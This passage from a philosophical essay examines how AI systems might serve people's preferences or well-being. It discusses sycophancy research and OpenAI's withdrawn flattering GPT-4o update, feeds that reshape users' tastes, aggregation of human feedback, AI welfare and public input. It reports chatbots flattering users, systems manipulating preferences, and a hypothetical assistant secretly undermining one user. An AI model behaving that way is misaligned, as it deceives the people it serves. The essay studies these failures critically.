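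This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn informed preferences from behaviour without assuming anything about what is good. To find a person's informed preferences, a machine has to separate her mistakes from her aims, and it can't do that from her behaviour alone. But the further assumption it needs is about psychology, so it doesn't have to be a theory of well-being. In the chess case, it can be a fact about memory and calculation.

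Jack, the smoker, is a harder case. A machine could conclude that he prefers to quit and often gives in to a craving, or that he prefers to smoke and went to the doctor because people expected it of him. Both explanations fit the twenty cigarettes and the appointment. Many people would choose the first, probably in part because they think health is worth more than cigarettes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the machine assume that people use limited time and attention sensibly, which they call resource rationality. The machine then gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This favours Jack's considered judgement over his habit, as Harsanyi did, without claiming that health is good. But it still takes his considered judgement to represent what he wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe the assumption's appeal as partly normative. A designer perhaps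 needs no view about what is good for Jack, but does need one about what it is for him to think well.

### Approval and benefit

A chatbot that learns from approval can easily improve its scores by telling people what they like to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They compared how eleven chatbots and human advisers responded when people described something they had done. The chatbots endorsed it about 50 per cent more often than the humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants considered written accounts of a quarrel, and in the other they talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. Some got flattering responses and others did not.

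People who got flattering responses became more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments measured what people said soon afterwards, not what they later did or how their friendships fared. Someone could also object that repairing a quarrel isn't always good, and that some participants may have been right to hold out. But a preference theorist can find fault with the chatbot's answers without settling this. A person who asks whether she behaved badly presumably wants to know, and agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everybody gives her no information. She approves of the answer because she doesn't realise this, so her approval doesn't show what she would want if she were informed, or what is good for her.

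OpenAI had met the same problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become absurdly flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is a developer's account of its own failure and not an experiment, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. But it is a fairly clear case of a system that won people's immediate approval without giving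 them what they wanted once they saw the pattern.

Developers now also write down how their models should treat a user's wishes. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the model should attend to what a person immediately wants, her deeper goals and unstated standards, her right to make her own decisions and her long-term well-being. Reliance on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; a user who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. This condition is close to an informed-preference test. But the constitution also directs the model to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, and describes flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, which sounds more like an objective list. When a legal activity endangers only the user, the model should generally favor her autonomy.

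OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, likewise says that the assistant should help users and not flatter them. If a request conflicts with the user's broader goals, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect her decision. It thus judges her wish largely by her other wishes, as Harsanyi did. The two documents would probably lead to similar behaviour with the teacher. Both would allow a model to mention the cold house and then help her raise money for the organ. But Anthropic's gives the model more room to care about the cold house for her sake, even if warmth isn't among her goals.

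### Systems that change what people prefer

A system can also raise its score by changing the person whose choices determine it. Russell's example is the software that selects items for people's social media feeds. He argues that software designed to maximise clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable than by showing them what they already like, and that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict.

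Suppose a reader sees 100 articles a month and clicks on 40 of them when they are varied. If the software shows her only angry political articles, she clicks on 30 in the first month, but she then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 60 in each later month. Over a year, the varied feed gets 12 × 40 = 480 clicks and the angry one gets 30 + 11 × 60 = 690. Software that learns to maximise clicks over the year therefore has an incentive to change her tastes, whereas software that considers only the current month's clicks would change them only by accident. The incentive exists even though nobody told the software to change her tastes, and the software needs no concept of politics to act on it.

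The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how far feeds have changed anyone's politics. In *Human Compatible*, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his later article, he says more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

Assistants that take instructions may have a similar incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system that is rewarded according to the user's current request and adds up its rewards across requests. It earns more if she asks for easy things, so it has a reason to persuade her to ask for them. They suggest designing systems that have preferences between outcomes only while her requests stay the same, and none between one series of requests and another. Such a system would try to do whatever she asked but would have no reason to influence her requests. They admit that it is still unclear how to build such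 systems at scale.

Scoring a system by the preferences people had before they met it would also remove the incentive. It would rule out the angry feed, much as going by a woman's present preferences ruled out the pill that would make her forget her husband. But a system that taught a child to love music would get no credit for her new love of it. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035 or some average of the two, and leaves the question open. A human observer usually plays no part in the change, but a machine that talks to someone every day for thirteen years will have helped form the preferences it consults.

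### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these troubles come from treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, so a machine that records only the ranking often lacks the information to extend it to new options. The teacher's preference for the organ over a new kitchen doesn't show whether she would also prefer a piano for the school, because that depends on whether she cares about music, the church or the promise to her friend.

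They also raise more technical objections. Many systems represent what someone wants as a sum of rewards, one for each moment. The value of keeping a promise depends on what the person said earlier, so such a sum can't express it unless the designers include the promise in the description of every later moment. A single score also implies that a person can rank any two options, but someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may be unable to say that either is better or that the two are equally good.

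The authors therefore propose that a machine should first model how people evaluate options by several standards, then how they weigh those standards against one another where they can, and finally how they decide. The authors still accept scores for some tasks, such as groceries, travel or homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality and a score may summarise this well enough. For an assistant that helps with all of a person's life, they prefer standards suited to the assistant's social role.

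The approach they criticise is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 per cent based values on principles.

The review leaves little doubt that the approach is common, but its exact figures deserve some caution. The authors searched for papers published up to 2024 that cited any of four well-known papers on training systems with human feedback, so they were likely to find work that relied on preferences. They report that their readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average, but the rates they list for individual questions average only about 70 per cent. The readers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether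 a paper defined values, but they would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time if each had answered at random, saying no 79 per cent of the time.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing preferences with what they call thick models of value. They argue that a preference ordering mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. If a woman puts her career before her family, her preference ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. They also consider it inadequate to write values down in ordinary language, as AI developers do in their constitutions. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't by itself determine whether to give them, refuse or explain the ideas.

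A thick model restricts what can count as a value without listing the values. The authors compare it to a grammar, which constrains sentences but doesn't dictate what anyone says. A designer might count as values only what a person regards as part of living well, which would exclude merely useful things such as getting rich. Other possible requirements are that a value come from real practices or hard choices, that it remain good from many points of view, or that a new value improve on an old one, for example by accounting for something the old one overlooked.

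One method that Edelman and colleagues describe already works somewhat like this. Researchers asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model conducts the interview and asks what each person would pay attention to in choosing the words. Two people who disagree about abortion may both answer that they would look for signs that the girl was frightened or had nobody to talk to. Asking for preferences instead would have divided people over what she should do, and asking for principles might have produced slogans. The interview answers are useful to an assistant that has to reply to her, but they don't settle what it should say if she asks where the nearest clinic is. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

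A preferentist can accept much of this, because recording a person's reasons for a preference helps to predict her other preferences. He will object, though, when a model discards what people say they care about. Edelman and colleagues want models to pick out things most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community. But the contented hermit doesn't want community, and a dealer may love making money the way other people love chess. Somebody has to judge whether the hermit has overlooked a value and whether the dealer has mistaken a means for an end.

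If the hermit and the dealer judge for themselves, after reflection and with good information, the model comes very close to serving their informed preferences about how to live. Other people would need some authority to judge for them. Calling their standard a grammar doesn't give them that authority, because a real grammar excludes only what speakers of the language would reject.

Edelman and colleagues fairly answer that preferentists rely on outside judgements too. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or when an addiction disqualifies a choice, and a preference ordering contains neither decision. The comparison between Dora's two explanations supports them, since even the simplest inference from behaviour depends on an assumption that the behaviour didn't provide. But judging that the hermit doesn't know what company is like is different from judging that he is wrong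 not to want it. He can answer the first judgement by describing the years he spent in a town. If a designer then still gives him a system that keeps suggesting clubs, the designer is no longer correcting his information.

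## Whose preferences a system should serve

The hermit lives alone, so a designer who understands what he wants can usually just give it to him. Most systems have many users who want incompatible things, and what one user asks for often affects people who aren't users. Some systems may also come to have preferences of their own. A designer therefore has to decide whose preferences count and what a system should do when they conflict.

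### A present for Clippy

Writers on AI safety often use the example of Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a woman wants to do Clippy a favor.

An outside observer can start from preferences by listing everyone who ranks the ways the world could go. She then helps someone on the list by bringing about what that individual ranks higher. Clippy is on the list and ranks outcomes with more paperclips higher, so she makes some paperclips. She doesn't need to ask whether paperclips are good for Clippy, and Clippy doesn't need to find out that she made them.

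If she starts from welfare, she identifies the beings whose lives can go well or badly, and helps them by making their lives go better. If only feelings matter and Clippy has none, she can't benefit it at all. Even if Clippy does have a welfare, paperclips may not add to it. Clippy would agree to be melted down if its metal made more paperclips than it could produce by continuing to work. She should then melt it down if she starts from preferences, but if she starts from welfare, she may have to say that doing so would end whatever good there was in Clippy's life.

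Someone who starts from welfare will sometimes pass over an option that people want more, and would still want more after careful reflection. If she believes in facts about what is good for people, she can say she is following those facts. If she thinks all values come from somebody's attitudes, she is following her own attitudes, and Clippy could ask why hers should decide.

Starting from preferences avoids this, but commits the observer to serving whatever anyone happens to want. If a distant factory produced thousands of unfeeling AIs, each with a goal chosen at random, she would have to work for all of them. If enough of them wanted to make paperclips, their preferences could outweigh those of a town that needed the steel for a hospital.

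An observer also has to decide what has preferences. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks whether a thermostat prefers a room to be at 22.5 degrees. He might give its preference a tiny weight, but he would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for half a minute. He is also more inclined to count aliens without consciousness than companies, though companies pursue goals too. He suspects this may be because he can more easily imagine being the alien. So an observer who refuses to judge what is good for others may still rely on her own sympathies to decide whose preferences count.

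She could avoid the question by just trading with Clippy, as Sugden's appeal to mutual advantage suggests, but a Clippy with no property would then get nothing.

### Desires without feelings

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI agents may already have well-being. They mean agents that combine a language model with a memory and a program that makes the model observe, plan and act. Their main example is a 2023 agent in a simulated town called Smallville. Its starting description included a desire to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

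The argument from desire theories has three premises:

1. A being's life goes better when it gets what it wants.
2. To want something is to be in a state that guides behaviour in the right way, given one's beliefs. Most theories of desire don't also require feelings.
3. The sentence about the party guides the agent's behaviour in that way.

It follows that holding the party is good for the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is probable enough to matter morally, though they don't claim to have proved it.

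The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being without consciousness, and these agents may not be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave open whether they are, but also deny that well-being requires consciousness. They argue that a sleeping person's life can improve while she experiences nothing, because her desires can still be satisfied. They then imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and give it a single constant experience of a plain white field. The being is now conscious, but it's hard to believe that satisfying its desires is good for it only because it sees the white field.

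This shows that not just any experience will do. The objector can agree and add that what a being wants must *appeal* to it, which experiencing a white field doesn't ensure. Heathwood's theory, on which only genuine attraction counts, lends some support to this reply. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches that action by reasoning from its basic goals. But Quinn's Radio Man could plan an efficient tour of every radio shop in town without any enthusiasm. If he gains nothing from it, perhaps the party planner gains nothing either. Harsanyi would find the agent harder to exclude, because his theory requires an informed ranking but not attraction.

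Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also want to avoid attributing well-being to companies and fictional characters. They propose that something has no desires of its own if each of its actions results from somebody else's thoughts about that action, as with a puppet. A company sues only because a lawyer believes that it is suing and files the papers. The party planner passes this test because nobody else decides on each invitation. Somebody did write its goal, though, and could write the same goal into any number of agents.

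### A thousand copies

Suppose 100 residents want a park on an empty site. A firm runs 1,000 copies of one program, and each copy wants a data centre there. All these preferences are equally strong.

The data centre wins by 1,000 to 100 if each copy counts as much as a resident, and the park wins by 100 to 0 if the copies don't count at all. The data centre wins whenever each copy counts for more than a tenth of a resident.

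An official who is unsure might multiply the copies' weight by the probability that they count. If she thinks it is 5 per cent, their weight is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the park wins. If the firm starts another 1,001 copies, their weight rises to 0.05 × 2,001 = 100.05, and the data centre wins. However small the probability, the firm can make up for it with more copies.

She could count all the copies as one, since the firm has only repeated a single wish. But the residents may all want the park for the same reason, and nobody would count them as one person. The copies may also become less alike if they spend a year doing different work and forming different memories.

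She could instead fix the program's weight before anyone copies it and let the copies share it, much as Sobel's autonomy principle gives each person a fixed weight. The firm would then gain nothing by making copies. But each copy would count for a thousandth of a resident, which is indefensible if a copy can suffer as badly as a resident can. The official might therefore make the copies share one weight when they want something done with the land, but count each of them fully when somebody proposes to hurt them. This seems sensible, but she would have to distinguish what the copies want from what is good or bad for them, and she can't do that from their preferences alone.

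### A tenant and a landlord

People's preferences conflict even when everyone agrees that they all count. Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to repair her damp bedroom wall now, but he would rather wait until spring, when his builder is cheaper. He asks an AI assistant to write a letter blaming the damp on her drying clothes indoors, though the photographs he uploads show a broken gutter. She asks the same assistant how to answer him, and mentions that she can't afford to move.

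An assistant that simply serves its user will write him the most persuasive letter it can, and then write her the most persuasive reply. It will not disclose her remark about money. Much like a lawyer for each side, it treats each user's preferences as reason enough to act, without comparing them with anyone else's or asking what is good for either person.

Lawyers, though, argue before a judge, and nobody judges between the tenant and the landlord unless one of them goes to court. Without an assistant, the tenant would face an expert letter alone, and even with one she might not be the landlord's equal. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and divided a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget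 matched the one that person wanted. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the match was 90 out of 100, because a tenth of the money went to a different priority.

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes in numbers. They also had more influence with some underlying models than others, the most with Claude Opus 5 and the least with Mistral Large. The researchers varied the instructions and models at random, so they can attribute the differences in influence to them, at least among simulated people. A landlord with twenty flats has more practice at instructing an assistant than a tenant with a damp wall, and may be able to pay for a better model.

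An assistant that aggregates everyone's preferences would decide for itself who should get their way. Suppose that, on a common scale, an immediate repair is worth 8 to a tenant and waiting is worth 5 to her landlord. The assistant will favour the repair, and it will have a reason to write a weak letter on the landlord's behalf without telling him. But if the tenant has grown so used to the damp that the repair is worth only 3 to her, the assistant will side with the landlord, even though the damp is just as bad for her lungs.

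This approach assumes that people's claims are proportional to the strength of their preferences. That assumption is easiest to defend if satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a small group would then decide how much everyone else's preferences counted. They also doubt that any developer who could realistically build such an impartial system would have an incentive to do so.

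### What human feedback adds up to

Companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers already combine many people's preferences, but rarely by a rule chosen for its fairness. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a system trained on the pooled ratings of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those ratings, not the preferences of society.

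In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether the usual method even makes users well off on average. The method fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as if they came from a single "mythical" user. Suppose a chatbot can give a technical answer or a plain one. Sixty of every hundred users slightly prefer the technical answer, which is worth 0.5 to them, compared with 0.2 for the plain one. The other forty can't follow the technical answer, so it is worth 0 to them, compared with 1 for the plain one. The plain answer has a higher average value (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52) than the technical one (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), even though most users prefer the technical one.

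Which answer wins depends on β, the reliability of people's choices. If β is 10, almost everyone chooses correctly, and the technical answer wins about 57 per cent of comparisons. If β is 1, people often choose the wrong answer, and the technical one wins only about 45 per cent. The less reliable choosers produce the better result because people make fewer mistakes about things that matter a lot to them, so their choices contain some information about the strength of their preferences. If nobody made mistakes, a slight preference would lead to the same choice as a strong one.

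Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average divided by the average a method actually achieves. In this example, the distortion is 0.52/0.3, or about 1.7, if the technical answer wins. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves that guarantee, though it would still choose the technical answer here. The usual method's distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real users. The calculation also assumes that a score of 1 means the same for everyone.

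The obvious solution is to give each group the answer it prefers. If half the users value only one answer and half value only the other, any policy that treats them all alike averages 0.5, while a policy that separates them averages 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a way to do this for overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, letting it learn from only one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

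Serving each person's own preferences works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. A system can reply to the tenant and the landlord in different styles, but whether the landlord repairs the wall this winter is a single decision that affects them both.

Some conflicts may arise only because researchers ask people to pick a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79 per cent of its prompts, at least one losing answer had met the same threshold of majority support as the winner. Asking the tenant and the landlord what they could accept might reveal a compromise that asking for their first choices would not, such as the landlord mending the gutter now and repainting in the spring.

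### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This standard goes further than Harsanyi's informed preferences because it also depends on improving people's characters and on agreement among them. Preferences have authority only after this improvement, but satisfying them need not be good for the people who have them.

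One could apply Yudkowsky's idea to the landlord, although Yudkowsky wasn't writing about household assistants. If the landlord saw the bedroom and thought about what kind of man he wanted to be, he might want to mend the gutter. In that case, he wouldn't really want a letter blaming her washing.

The landlord's conclusions may depend on how he reflects. He may decide that tenants exaggerate if he talks to other landlords, or that landlords do if he spends a winter in a damp flat. Tomasik warns that there is no unique way to idealise preferences and that different ways may give very different results, though he would still rather choose a plausible one than not idealise them at all. Whoever makes that choice for millions of people has a great deal of power over them. The result, like Harsanyi's "true" preferences, may also be something that nobody actually wants, and the landlord could correctly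 object that he had asked for a letter.

He may also reflect as well as anyone could and still prefer the money. His wishes then conflict with the tenant's, and the proposal gives the assistant no answer about the wall.

### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have an assistant follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in its behaviour could agree to. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and avoids harming other people on her behalf.

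Under such standards, the assistant could tell the landlord that his photographs show a broken gutter and refuse to help him blame the washing. It could still help him explain his costs and propose a date. It would help the tenant reply and look up her rights, but it wouldn't invent an illness for her. It wouldn't reveal what either had told it in confidence, or secretly try to make one of them win. On this view, the assistant uses each person's preferences to see what they need help with, but the standards get their authority from agreement. Nobody has to measure everyone's gains on one scale or say what makes a life go well.

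People may agree to bad terms because they are in a weak position. A tenant who can't afford to move might accept a rule that lets assistants write anything legal for landlords, if the alternative is having no flat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are attracted to Scanlon's stronger requirement, that nobody could reasonably reject the standards. This protects the tenant, but somebody then has to judge which objections are reasonable. Deciding that her objection to a damp bedroom outweighs the landlord's objection to hiring an expensive builder requires comparing their burdens, which Scanlon's standard of urgency was an attempt to do.

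Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a scale for ranking all outcomes. They may well be right, but such agreement can be shallow. Before their budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents wrote policy statements about groups of AI agents working together. The simulated participants were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as soon as the rules allowed. The researchers turned to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to disagree. Real people are probably harder to please, but a landlord and a tenant could both sign a statement that assistants must be fair to everybody, and learn only when a gutter breaks that they disagree about what fairness requires.

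### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask the public what standards their models should follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on matters where people might reasonably disagree and ranked four possible answers to each. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

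The 80 per cent is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of answers, as seems likely, random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI also notes that its reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people for reasons that have little to do with the written rules. The company chose the prompts, required participants to be able to read English, and didn't ask them whether the changes it drew from their answers matched what they meant.

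OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It had a reason not to simply follow the survey, since participants judged one conversation at a time and didn't have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a large scale. But the company then relied on its own view of which harms mattered enough to override the participants' answers.

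Anthis and colleagues gave people a more active part. They had 746 people help divide an AI safety budget through three methods: joining a discussion themselves, being interviewed by an AI agent that then spoke for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, and the single AI came last. Using agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in reported satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. However, everyone else in the discussions was an AI playing an invented person, so participants never lost an argument to someone who would have to live with the result. People's satisfaction with a process also doesn't prove that it serves them, as the popularity of flattering chatbots shows.

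Any set of rules will apply to people who dislike them. In 2023 Anthropic had members of the public help write principles for a model, an approach called collective constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the chosen principles govern the model even when its user disagreed with them, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the process for offering no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that most research on public input concerns systems still under development, but that people also need a way to raise problems together after release. The tenant, for example, would probably have had no opinion about letters from landlords until she received one.

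### What an accepted procedure leaves open

Some decisions can be made without knowing what is good for people, as long as everybody accepts the procedure. If a landlord and a tenant agree to toss a coin to decide whether the builder comes on Monday or Tuesday, nobody has to work out which day would be better for whom.

In larger procedures, someone has to decide what to ask. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Counting everyone's answers equally makes sense if the aim is to give users what they would enjoy, but if the aim is to do what is best overall, the copyright holders might deserve a veto. We can't tell from the answers which aim is right, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule for combining answers from the standard for judging that rule.

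Someone must also decide whose answers count, and how much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people judge whether a chatbot's words are harmful, those most directly affected should perhaps have more say. This is reasonable, but we need some idea of harm to identify those people. If people vote on the procedure, someone still has to decide who votes. Letting everyone who wants the site vote, for example, would favor the firm with 1,000 copies.

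Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that we could instead start from cooperation and use it to decide which beings have well-being. On their proposal, if a new kind of being has goals that conflict with ours, and political institutions could reduce the conflict, we should treat it as having well-being unless we find a good reason not to. We could then treat Clippy as having well-being without settling whether it feels anything. Like mutual advantage, though, the proposal gives no reason to include those who can't bargain, such as newborn babies.

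People who design a procedure therefore still seem to rely heavily on a theory of well-being when they decide who takes part, what participants consider and which results they may not choose. That theory can be quite modest, though. Hedonists, preference theorists and list theorists can agree that a damp bedroom is normally bad for the person who sleeps in it, and they can write rules for assistants together without agreeing on why it is bad.

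They will disagree about a tenant who knows exactly how the damp is harming her lungs, has got used to it, and says she would rather not bother the landlord. A rule could require the assistant to drop the subject, or to keep raising it for her own good. The second rule would rest on a view about what is good for her that she doesn't share, even if every landlord and tenant in the country had voted for it.
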